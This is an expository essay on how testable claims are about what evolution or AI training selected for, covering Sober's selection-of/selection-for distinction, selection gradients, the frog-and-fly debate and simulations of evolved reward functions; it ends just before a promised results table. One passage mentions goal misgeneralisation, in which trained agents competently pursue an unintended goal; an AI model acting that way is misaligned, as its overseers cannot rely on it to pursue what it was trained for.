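# How testable are explanations of what an evolved or trained system was selected for?

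## What was selected, what is rewarding and what is pursued

People often explain a feature of an animal or a machine by pointing to a past process that kept or strengthened whatever did well by some standard. Biologists and psychologists say that animals find sugar, sex or exploration rewarding because these once contributed to reproductive success. Engineers say that a program plays chess well because its training rewarded winning. Biologists can study the living animal for as long as they like but have hardly any record of the selection that shaped it. Engineers, by contrast, have the training record, including the exact number the training procedure computed, but may still not know what the finished system will try to bring about.

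Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, make a version of the claim that people like sugar because liking it helped their ancestors reproduce, in one sentence qualified with "presumably". That claim contains at least four others: that people inherit the liking and do not simply pick it up from those around them; that their ancestors varied in how much they liked sugar; that ancestors who liked it more left more descendants because they did; and that the liking spread for that reason, not by luck or because it came attached to something else that was useful.

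It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these four claims for evidence for all of them. Newborns make pleased faces at sugar water, which is a good reason to think people don't have to learn to like sweetness from their culture. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, attributed 30% of the variation in liking for a sugar solution to genetic differences among Finnish twins, and 48% among British ones. Those percentages describe differences among people alive now. If selection had made everyone's liking identical, the figure would be zero even though the liking would still be inherited. A twin study therefore cannot show that our ancestors varied in their liking, let alone that the variation affected how many children they had. Two people could also accept all four claims and still disagree about how liking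 sweetness was beneficial. The usual explanation is that it helped people find energy-rich food such as fruit, while a 2025 review, *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, raises the possibility that it gets babies to drink more breast milk, which is sweet.

### Natural selection and what it produces

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals of a species differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents in those differences, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In Darwin's example, long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and have more pups, which also have long legs. Over many generations long legs spread through the population, without any foresight in the process.

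Variants can also leave different numbers of offspring by chance, which biologists call drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Darwin's theory as requiring the stronger claim that the variation caused the difference in the number of offspring.

Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, or copies of its genes, in a given environment. The word "expected" is needed because if fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares to fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and lightning can kill a very fit wolf before it breeds. The definition includes copies of genes because an animal that helps its sister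 raise young also passes on the genes they share.

An adaptation is a trait that is present because there was selection for it. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) wrote that there is selection for a trait only if having the trait causes greater reproductive success. Selection of a trait means only that the trait spread through selection, whether or not it caused that success. Buss and colleagues used bones as an example. Ancestors with plenty of calcium in their bones presumably reproduced more successfully because the bones were strong. The bones were also white, so whiteness spread along with strength, but whiteness is a by-product, a trait that is present because it accompanied another trait that there was selection for.

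Gould and Vrba (1982) complained that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for features that raise fitness now, however they arose. The sugar claim relies on the first, historical sense. Liking sugar may well do harm in a city full of soft drinks, but that would not count against the claim.

### Reward signals and training objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, acts and receives a single number, the reward signal. It then adjusts its choices to collect a larger total over time. The term "reward signal" also applies to animals, but *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, follows neuroscience in distinguishing the reward, such as sugar, from the reward signal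 that certain neurons produce in response to it. An animal's reward signals all come from inside its body. Some are products of evolution, and the animal acquires others when it learns that one thing predicts another.

A training objective is a quantity, defined by a formula that someone writes, that a training procedure repeatedly computes and improves by adjusting the system's internal settings. The objective is usually the total reward for a reinforcement learning agent, while for a language model in its first stage of training it is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

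Natural selection has no such step. Wolves catch prey or go hungry, and no part of the process adds anything up. Fitness is the biologist's summary of what tends to happen, and it has proved surprisingly hard to write down. Suppose one organism and all its descendants leave two offspring in every generation, while another's line leaves one offspring in one generation and three in the next (the philosopher Robert Brandon's example). Both average two. But over two generations the steady line multiplies by four and the fluctuating line by three, so average offspring number cannot be the whole of fitness. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed this definition in 2013:

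F = exp( lim (t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) · ln φ(ω, t) dω )

Here ω is one possible line of descent from the organism, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω, t) is its size at time t. The formula gives a long-run growth factor, averaged on a logarithmic scale over every future the organism's descendants might have. This factor is 2 for the steady line and the square root of 3, about 1.73, for the fluctuating one. Even if the formula is a good definition, wolf packs do not calculate a limit over infinitely many generations.

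Natural selection also does not reliably increase fitness. Fitter variants replace less fit ones, but Sober pointed out that the average number of offspring in a population usually cannot keep rising, because food and space run out. In AI training, an engineer would assume there was a fault if the objective stayed flat for that long.

### Four things "selecting for" can mean

Someone who asks what evolution or a training run "was selecting for" may want to know what quantity the process scores. For a training run, the exact answer is the training objective. Strictly speaking, there is no such answer for natural selection, and people offer fitness as a stand-in.

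People who ask what a system was selected for may instead want to know which property caused success, which is what Sober meant by "selection for". In the sugar case, that property may be the liking for sugar itself, which led our ancestors to eat energy-rich food.

They may mean the reward signal that selection produced, in this case the brain's response when sugar touches the tongue. In a reinforcement learning program, by contrast, a designer usually supplies the reward signal before training starts, and the training objective is built from it.

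Finally, they may mean the learned goal, which is the outcome that the finished system's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations it was not selected or trained in. A person who reaches for a diet drink wants something sweet, though the drink contains almost no energy. Sweetness is a proxy, a feature that accompanied success in the past environment but may not in a new one.

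Singh and colleagues built a simulation in which all four are easy to see. Their agent lived on a small grid with two boxes of food, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. The researchers searched a large set of reward signals for the one that led a learning agent to eat most often. That signal rewarded eating, but it also made opening a box rewarding to a hungry agent, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself. Agents that learned from this signal ran back and forth between the boxes, opening them and eating. The score was the number of meals, rewarding the opening of boxes was part of what caused success, the signal was a short table of numbers, and the agents pursued open boxes and food.

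Reward signal and goal are probably the pair that people run together most often. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, separated agents that get a lot of reward from agents that pursue it. His test is a choice between receiving the reward without eating the pizza and eating the pizza without receiving the reward. Only an agent that reliably takes the reward counts as a "reward optimizer". The test makes sense for animals too, and the answer is not obvious, since animals that lack for nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. (That shows what they do once they have felt it, which is not quite the same as having wanted it all along.)

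### Three inferences

The sugar claim is an inference from a present trait to past selection. Investigators can study how early the trait appears, how much people differ in it, and whether related species share it. They have no data on the ancestors who liked sugar less, how many children those ancestors had, or how else they differed. Many histories can produce the same trait, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* attributes the difficulty of finding good evidence to this poor access to the past. The inference also depends on assumptions about ancient diets, genetics and development, each of which needs its own support.

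Someone who trains a system and wants to know what it will pursue has to reason forward from the training objective to the learned goal. She has the formula for the score, the training data and often saved copies of the system from during training, but no way to get from the score to the goal. For example, if a game awards points for collecting keys and every key in training is yellow, a program that pursues keys and one that pursues yellow objects can earn exactly the same points, so she cannot tell from the points which one she has. Researchers have trained agents that went on to pursue the wrong goal competently, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation.

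It is also possible to ignore the history and infer the goal from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this formally: it looks for the reward function that an agent acts as if it were maximising. Behaviour is the one thing here that can be had in bulk, at least from software. An experimenter can also intervene, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed, for instance by offering sweetness without the calories. The trouble is that behaviour does not single out one reward function. As Singh and colleagues noted, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In their set-up a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, so adding 1 to the reward at every step adds about 100 to the total of every course of action over a long life, and whichever was best before is still best. (Where an agent can end its own run early, the constant does matter,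 because longer runs collect more of it.)

Explanations of animal rewards also depend on inferring from behaviour what the animal pursues. Before asking why selection made people pursue sweetness, researchers have to establish that people pursue sweetness itself and not, say, the energy that usually comes with it. If that inference is wrong, the evolutionary explanation accounts for a goal people don't have.

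### What "untestable" can mean

People who call an explanation of this kind untestable may mean different things. The most serious complaint is that no possible observation could favour it over some rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this permanent problem from a temporary one, in which the evidence available so far is not enough to choose between the rivals.

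Few claims about past selection are untestable in principle. An observer able to run experiments at the time could have found out whether ancestors with a weaker taste for sugar left fewer descendants because of it. But the evidence may not have survived, and two hypotheses that disagree about what happened can fit what remains equally well. A new source of evidence could then distinguish between them.

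No amount of finished, optimal behaviour would reveal the constant added to a reward function, so that kind of data cannot uniquely identify the reward function. The constant can still affect how an agent learns. In the box simulation, when Singh and colleagues restricted the signal to rewarding eating alone, the best version gave hunger a small negative value instead of zero. Given the agent's starting expectations, this made untried actions look better than tried ones, so the agent explored more efficiently. Two signals that lead to the same best behaviour can therefore affect learning differently, and an observer might be able to tell them apart by watching the agent learn.

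A much milder complaint is that nobody has tested the hypothesis yet, but that doesn't make it untestable. If the taste for sugar was selected because of milk, species whose milk contains little sugar should be informative, especially those whose adults eat fruit.

The complaint that most often applies is probably that a hypothesis has been tested only against weak rivals. Newborns' pleased faces when they taste sugar are strong evidence against the idea that people learn to like it from the sweets they are given. But they don't help us decide whether the liking was selected for its role in finding fruit or in drinking milk, because both hypotheses predict them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on adaptationism, biologists still publish claims that a trait is the best available design without specifying a single alternative. People can make the same mistake with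 trained systems. An engineer who tries her key-collecting program on a thousand new levels, all with yellow keys, has shown that it learned something, but she hasn't tested whether it pursues keys or just yellow objects.

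## Selection of a trait and selection for it

Biologists have an example similar to the yellow keys. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Sober imagines a population in which some animals have hearts and the rest have none, so the same animals pump and thump. Some generations later, all of them have hearts. Pumping and thumping have spread equally far and fast, yet almost anyone would say there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. Since the two traits were equally common throughout, something other than their frequency must make that true.

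Sober defines selection for a trait in terms of causation. There was selection for the heart's pumping because pumping caused animals to survive and reproduce better, but there was no selection for its thumping, which had no such effect. Sober pointed out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) that selection for a trait also depends on the alternatives in the population. A feeble heart can be selected for if the other animals have no heart, but selected against if they have strong ones.

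Sober illustrates the difference between selection of and selection for with a child's toy, a closed tube with several disks across the inside. The disks have holes in them, and the holes are smaller in each disk further down. The balls come in three sizes, and each size has its own colour: the largest are red, the middling ones yellow and the smallest green. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of small balls and selection of green balls, but selection only for being small. A small red ball, had there been one, would have dropped through the holes, and a large green one would have stuck. (One could just as well treat staying at the top as winning, and then there is selection for being large. Either way it is size that matters and not colour.)

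### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

In a 2007 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, and said that no version of Darwin's theory he had heard of could answer the question. An architect who rests a dome on arches also creates roughly triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels, which Gould and Lewontin made famous in 1979. We know the arches are there to hold up the dome, and not to make room for the spandrels, because that is what the architect intended. Polar bears had no designer whose intentions could settle the question about their color in the same way.

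Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned this worry into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober reconstructs its main argument in four premises, where T and T* are traits that exactly the same individuals have:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as "if T and T* had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not".
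2. Those claims can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is never selection for T but not for T*. This claim is much stronger than the common complaint that biologists tell stories about adaptation without enough evidence. If the argument works, there is no fact for a biologist to discover when she runs an experiment to find out which of two traits is helping her insects survive.

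Sober accepts that selection has no mind and that the what-if claims must be true, though he says these claims need refining. Gene knockouts suggest one reason why. Suppose two genes always occur together in the wild. In the laboratory, a biologist can disable each gene alone, then both, and compare how well the animals do. If disabling gene A does harm and disabling gene B does not, that is good evidence that A is the one that matters. But if each gene can do the other's job, only animals that lack both do worse. Someone who asked only whether an animal would have done worse without A would miss A's role.

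Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that experiments can separate causes that occur together. If whisky on ice makes you tipsy, you can drink the whisky neat, then try iced water, and see which one did it. But they object that nobody was running experiments when hearts evolved. There were only the animals that actually lived, and all the hearts that pumped blood also made a thumping noise.

They think the case is different when somebody does the choosing. Over about forty years, researchers bred silver foxes for tameness, and the tame foxes also developed floppy ears, short curly tails and piebald coats. Fodor said that there was selection for tameness and not for curly tails. But the reason he gave in the London Review of Books was that curly tails don't increase fitness and are merely linked to tameness. The philosopher Tim Lewens replied that this is Sober's test, and that it makes no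 use of what the breeder intended. Lewens seems right. If the breeders had meant to choose tame foxes but their test had picked out foxes too sluggish to bite, there would have been selection for sluggishness.

The toy counts against the idea that only a mind or a law could support the what-if claims. Before the book came out, Fodor granted that the toy's structure is enough, because nothing of the wrong shape or size can get through. Sober asked why nature shouldn't contain mechanisms that do the same. A heart is also a mechanism, and it gets oxygen to an animal's tissues by moving blood, whether or not it makes a noise. In the book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini withdrew the concession and wrote that one might equally say the toy sorts for colour. As Sober noticed, they had written a page earlier that the balls' colour doesn't affect what happens to them.

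They also say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, and that this explanation doesn't require laws about mud. If so, it is hard to see why "hearts spread because they pumped blood" should require laws about hearts.

### Fisher's sex-ratio model

Sober thinks there are laws about selection for traits anyway, although biologists call them models. His example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. A parent with ten daughters can therefore expect thirty grandchildren, and a parent with ten sons only twenty. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, there is selection for producing daughters as long as males outnumber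 females.

This reasoning applies to any species that meets the conditions, and it also covers what would have happened if females had been in the majority. Suppose all the mothers who produced daughters happened to have spotted coats. Spots would spread too, but they would not explain why these mothers had more grandchildren.

Some philosophers would refuse to call Fisher's result a law, because it follows mathematically from its assumptions and they think laws have to be empirical. Sober replies that the argument fails either way, because if laws must be empirical, then something other than a mind or a law can support what-if claims, and if they needn't be, then there are laws about selection for traits.

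Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny that there are such laws because whether a trait helps depends so much on the circumstances. Being big, for example, is good for some animals and bad for others. Sober compared this with gravity. The pull on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, but there is still a law of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a law of fitness would have to deal separately with every kind of creature and environment, and they had heard that more than ten thousand species live in Central Park.

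That may well rule out a single law that covers every trait, but Fisher's model doesn't refer to kinds of creature either, only to sons, daughters and the resources needed to raise them. Sober needs only a collection of such models, each describing one sort of circumstance in which selection arises, and general rules about what selection does once it arises. Physicists likewise have separate laws for gravitational and electrical forces, and use F = ma to work out the effects of both.

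### The reply to critics

In a reply written for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complained that most reviewers had misread them. They said they had never denied that, when two traits always occur together, there is a fact about which one causes fitness, or that scientists can discover it. They called both denials preposterous. Their objection was that the theory of natural selection can't explain this fact. They argued that, according to the theory, only the strength of a trait's correlation with fitness affects the outcome, and traits that always occur together correlate with fitness equally.

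They don't hold to this position throughout. Elsewhere in the same reply they write that where there is no breeder, the distinction between traits selected for and free riders "can't be drawn". If they mean that nobody can draw it, they return to the view they disown. If they mean that the process of selection doesn't draw it, they are right, but it is hard to see why this is a problem, since small things fall through a sieve because they are small, even though the sieve has no concept of size or colour.

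Their objection to Sober's definition is better. Biologists want to say that there was selection for a trait because it caused reproductive success. If "selection for" just means that the trait caused reproductive success, this explains nothing, just as John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being unmarried. Sober agrees that the two are equivalent and says that they don't need to differ. But people who cite selection for pumping usually want to explain why hearts are common now. The claim that hearts are common because pumping kept their owners alive isn't true by definition, since it would be false if hearts had spread by drift.

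### Whether there is a fact and whether anyone can know it

Fodor told his critics more than once that they were confusing a question about what happened with a question about how we know. The philosopher Simon Blackburn had answered the puzzle about polar bears by pointing to ptarmigan and mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps all of these animals, while being white helps only when it camouflages them. Fodor replied in the London Review of Books that mountain hares had nothing to do with how polar bears got their colour. He is right, but the hares can still be evidence that the bears were selected for camouflage, even though only what happened to the bears makes this true.

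Present-day experiments can show what a trait was selected for only if the past population and its environment were similar enough to today's. Suppose a biologist muffles the sound of some animals' hearts and they do as well as before, but when she stops other animals' hearts from pumping, they die. She has learned what hearts do for living animals. But the first animals with hearts must have lived alongside relatives that survived without them, or there would have been no variation for selection to act on. The original advantage of a heart was therefore presumably smaller than the difference between life and death that she observed, and it may have been of a different kind.

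The surroundings can also change. Lewens suggested dyeing polar bears green. If the green bears survived and reproduced as well as the white ones, this would be evidence of selection for warm fur, with whiteness as a by-product. If they did worse, it would be evidence of selection for the colour. But either result would depend on today's seals and on how much snow is left for the bears to blend into. Experiments are a much better guide to past selection in insects that have become resistant to DDT than in polar bears, because biologists can still expose resistant and susceptible insects to the same poison. They are a very poor guide to past selection for a liking for sugar.

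### Measuring selection on traits that go together

Often nobody can change a trait at will, and a biologist has only measurements of each animal and a record of which ones survived. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced a way to separate direct selection on a trait from the effects of selection on the traits that go with it. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, they meant it partly as an answer to Gould and Lewontin, who had accused biologists of inventing stories about adaptation without strong evidence. The central equation is:

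S = Pβ

S lists how far the average of each trait shifts within a generation, for example the average wing length of a storm's survivors minus the average before the storm. P is a table of how much each trait varies and how closely the traits vary together. β lists the selection gradients, which biologists estimate by multiple regression. Each gradient is the change in relative fitness that goes with one more unit of a trait when the other measured traits stay the same. S therefore measures selection of traits, while β measures selection for them, provided that the regression has identified the real causes.

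Take two traits, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Suppose that only the first affects fitness, so that β = (0.5, 0). Then:

S₁ = (1 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.5

S₂ = (0.8 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.4

The second trait has no effect on fitness, yet its average rises by 0.4, four-fifths as much as the average of the trait that does affect fitness. A biologist who compared only the averages would think that both traits mattered. If she also knew P, she could calculate each trait's own effect on fitness, which for the second trait is (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.

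If the correlation is 1, both shifts equal β₁ + β₂. A shift of 0.5 in each trait then fits any two gradients that add up to 0.5 equally well, such as β = (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) or even (3, −2.5), where the second trait is very harmful. Measuring more animals wouldn't help, so β is not identifiable from this kind of data, much as different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. This is a numerical version of the heart example. The gradients can still have true values, and someone could start to estimate them by muffling half of the hearts, which would break the correlation.

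In practice, the difficulty begins well before the correlation reaches 1. With a correlation of 0.99 and the same β = (0.5, 0), the shifts are 0.5 and 0.495. If an error of 0.01 raises the second shift to 0.505, the calculated gradients are roughly 0.003 and 0.503, and the biologist will credit the wrong trait with almost the whole effect. With a correlation of 0.8, an error of the same size gives gradients of roughly 0.48 and 0.03, so the biologist will still credit the right trait.

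Lande and Arnold tried the method on bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The gradient was −0.74 for wing length and 0.58 for the size of the thorax, the middle section of the body, so shorter wings and a larger thorax were associated with survival. But bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, so comparing the dead with the survivors one trait at a time would have missed the benefit of a large thorax.

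Direct selection against a trait can leave its average unchanged. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, β = (0.5, −0.4) gives S = (0.18, 0), so the second trait is harmful but its average doesn't move. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a real case from experiments that Candolin published in 2004 on water boatmen, a kind of aquatic insect. The males have a broad, claw-like segment on each front leg. When they competed for mates, a large body helped and large leg segments hurt, but large males tended to have large segments, and Candolin found no net selection on segment size.

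The same insects show that Sober's definition needs a small correction. Females preferred males with large leg segments, so one trait helped a male by one route and harmed him by another. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, segment size would make no overall difference to a male's success, and the definition would imply that there was no selection for or against it. Jeler proposes that a trait should count as selected for if it contributes to success by some route, even if it does harm by another.

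The equation has limits that more data of the same kind won't remove. It separates direct from indirect selection only among the measured traits, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note. A biologist who measured only the useless second trait in the first example would get a gradient of 0.4 for it. Svensson reports that the dispute over what these regressions show about causes continues. S also covers only one generation, and a trait that parents don't pass on can be under strong selection without evolving.

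### The frog and the fly

Sometimes the difficulty is that several descriptions of what a single trait does are all true. Leopard frogs shoot out their tongues at small dark things that move past at the right distance and speed. They can't tell a fly from a pellet. Where the frogs evolved, enough of these things were flies to make snapping at them worthwhile. (Philosophers usually simplify the case by supposing that frogs eat only flies.) Was there selection for detecting flies, for detecting food or for detecting small dark moving things?

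Some philosophers need to know what a trait was selected for because they want to explain what mental states represent in terms of biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these philosophers generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for. On this view, the function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping explains why there was selection for hearts. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its detector's function is to signal flies, but has only had bad luck if the function is to signal small dark moving things.

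*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) sets out the usual way of choosing between the answers. If the dark specks had been pellets instead of flies, the detector wouldn't have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. Kim Sterelny concluded that the detector is therefore for flies. But Ruth Millikan used the same kind of argument to conclude that it is for food, since frogs would have had no use for flies that weren't food.

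Goode and Griffiths extended the argument. If food hadn't increased fitness, there would have been no selection for catching it, so the detector must be for things that increase fitness. By the same reasoning, all mental states of all animals would represent the same thing, namely things that increase fitness.

Goode and Griffiths concluded that the descriptions don't compete. Nobody asks whether a machine that lets only red balls through selects for redness or for colour. In their view an evolutionary theorist can say that the frog detects things that increase fitness, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a neuroanatomist that it detects moving dark spots. (Karen Neander has defended something close to the neuroanatomist's answer.)

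Artiga objects that the comparison with colour fails. Nothing can be red without being coloured, so no test could separate the two, but there can be flies that aren't food and food that isn't flies. He also argues that the standard argument misuses Sober's distinction. To find out what the toy sorts for, you keep the same tube and change the balls. But in the argument about red triangles, a different world produces a different detector, which shows what would have been useful there, not what the frog's actual detector did.

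Something small and dark moves past a frog, nerve cells in the frog's detector fire, its tongue shoots out, and it swallows a fly. The fly nourishes the frog, which lives to breed. "Small dark moving thing" describes what set off the detector, "fly" describes what the frog swallowed, and "food" describes why swallowing it helped the frog. All three describe the same causal history at different levels of detail, so even someone who had watched every frog that ever lived would have no reason to choose between them.

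The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar point about polar bears in the London Review of Books. Some ancestral bears had a genetic difference that made their fur paler. Their prey had more trouble seeing them, so they ate better and left more cubs. Whiteness and camouflage are both part of that history, but a coincidence, such as all the successful bears having been born on a Thursday, would not be. Fodor replied that whiteness and camouflage must be different, because a white bear would not be camouflaged in an orange landscape. That is true, but a biologist who knows that whiteness helped by making the bears hard to see already knows that it would not help there.

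Two descriptions of what a trait was selected for are rivals when they disagree about how the trait led to more offspring. "Fly" and "food" are rivals if the question is which property of the insect benefited the frog. A biologist could feed some frogs beetles as nourishing as flies, feed others flies with the nutrients removed, and see which frogs bred. Descriptions of what triggers the frog's snap can also be rivals. Suppose that some ancestral frogs snapped at dark moving things of any size and others only at small ones. Whether there was selection for choosiness about size then depends on whether it caused frogs to leave more young. If frogs never differed in this respect, there was no selection for it.

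None of this settles whether the frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. *How Frogs See the World* argues that Millikan's theory gives the wrong answer, because it includes being frog food in what the frog represents and leaves out being small, dark and moving. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same problem for the dragonfly, whose prey-detecting neurons might represent a mosquito or just something nutritious. Philosophers can agree entirely about how these detectors evolved and still disagree about which part of that history fixes what the animal represents, so more evidence about the history would not resolve their disagreement.

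"The liking for sugar was selected for detecting sugar" and "it was selected for finding energy" can describe the same history, in which sugar on the tongue was the trigger and energy was the benefit. But the fruit and milk explanations are rivals, because they differ on when ancestors with a weaker liking for sweetness did worse, while foraging or as babies.

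## How selection could shape what an animal finds rewarding

Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space, and hungry rats will sometimes explore one instead of eating. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory implied that animals find such things rewarding only because they have learned to connect them with food or some other bodily need. Singh and colleagues list the evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they can have learned much of a connection, and exploring stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas learned rewards fade without it. So exploring is probably innately rewarding, as sugar is. But it is less obvious how selection could have made it so, because looking out of a window provides no calories or offspring.

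### A search over reward functions

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this as a search problem with two levels. An outer process, which stands in for evolution, tries out reward functions, which are rules that assign a reward to each situation an agent can be in. For each one, an agent lives a life and learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. The agent never observes its own fitness. The outer process is looking for this reward function:

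r* = arg max (r ∈ R) E[ F(h) ], where w ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩

A is the agent, including how it learns and all its limitations. R is the set of reward functions it could have, and r is one of them. P gives the probability of each environment the agent might be born into, and w is one environment drawn from P. ⟨A(r), w⟩ stands for agent A living in w and learning from r, and h is the resulting history of everything the agent observed and did. F(h) is the fitness of that history, for example the number of offspring. E is the average over environments and over chance events in each life, and "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average fitness.

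R has to include a fitness-based reward, which rewards exactly what fitness counts. If fitness is the number of young, this reward comes only at each birth. The best reward function in R therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, but it often does better, and that needs explaining. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argued that an agent with a complete understanding of the world would do best by valuing only descendants, and that valuing eating and sex as well helps only agents without that understanding.

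Singh and colleagues first tried the idea on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one unit of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

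The food and water were in different corners in different lives, so each agent had to learn where they were. But an agent always needed water in order to eat, and the best reward function made use of this. Singh and colleagues expected that, in general, the reward captures what is the same in all the environments, while learning captures what is particular to one of them.

### Opening boxes

The box simulation uses the same grid, which has walls that divide it into four rooms with gaps between them. Fitness is the number of meals. The boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step, before the box opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step.

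The agent knows none of this at birth. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, b) is its estimate for the best action b available there. α sets the size of the correction, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count for slightly less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. With this rule, a reward's effect on the estimates spreads back to earlier actions about one step at a time. An agent that finds only eating rewarding can't learn how to get food until it has happened to walk to a closed box, open it and eat on the very next step. If opening boxes is rewarding too, the agent can start learning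 earlier, when it first opens a box.

Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on where the agent was. They did this under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all in the first half, so nothing they did could raise their fitness until step 10,000. The researchers meant this as an extreme version of a childhood spent playing. These are the best reward functions they found:

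| Agent's situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
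| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so the two half-open rows give the reward for opening one. With food throughout life, that reward is 0.1 or 0.2, while every other hungry situation has a slightly negative reward. When food comes late, the reward for opening a box is negative, but −0.01 is better than −0.05, and the agent learns from the difference. In the first two rows, a meal is worth 0.7 if the other box is still open and 0.3 if it has closed, so an agent gets more reward from eating if it has just come from the other box.

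Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly loitered beside one box and waited for it to close, instead of running back and forth between the boxes. In the condition with late food, the agents that liked opening boxes had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. They ate at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 on, while the others had to start learning at that point.

In the table, opening a box is worth 0.04 more than other hungry situations in the condition with late food, and at least 0.11 more when there is food throughout. One might have expected the opposite, because agents in the late-food condition had to keep opening boxes for 10,000 steps with nothing to eat. The researchers tried only a coarse set of values, so the exact figures may not mean much. Still, someone who tried to guess from the two reward functions which agents had grown up without food could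 easily guess wrong.

### Worms the agent can't see

In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the agent a different handicap. It lived on a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only from the same square. It planned better than the agent in the box simulation, since it built a model of how its actions changed its situation and worked out the best plan at every step. But its model included only what was in view, as if nothing else were relevant, so the agent couldn't take into account where it had already looked.

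The reward was a weighted sum of two features:

r = β₁ · ate + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

"Ate" is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately therefore scores 0 on the second feature, while returning to it after ten steps scores 0.9. The researchers searched for the best pair of weights, with these results:

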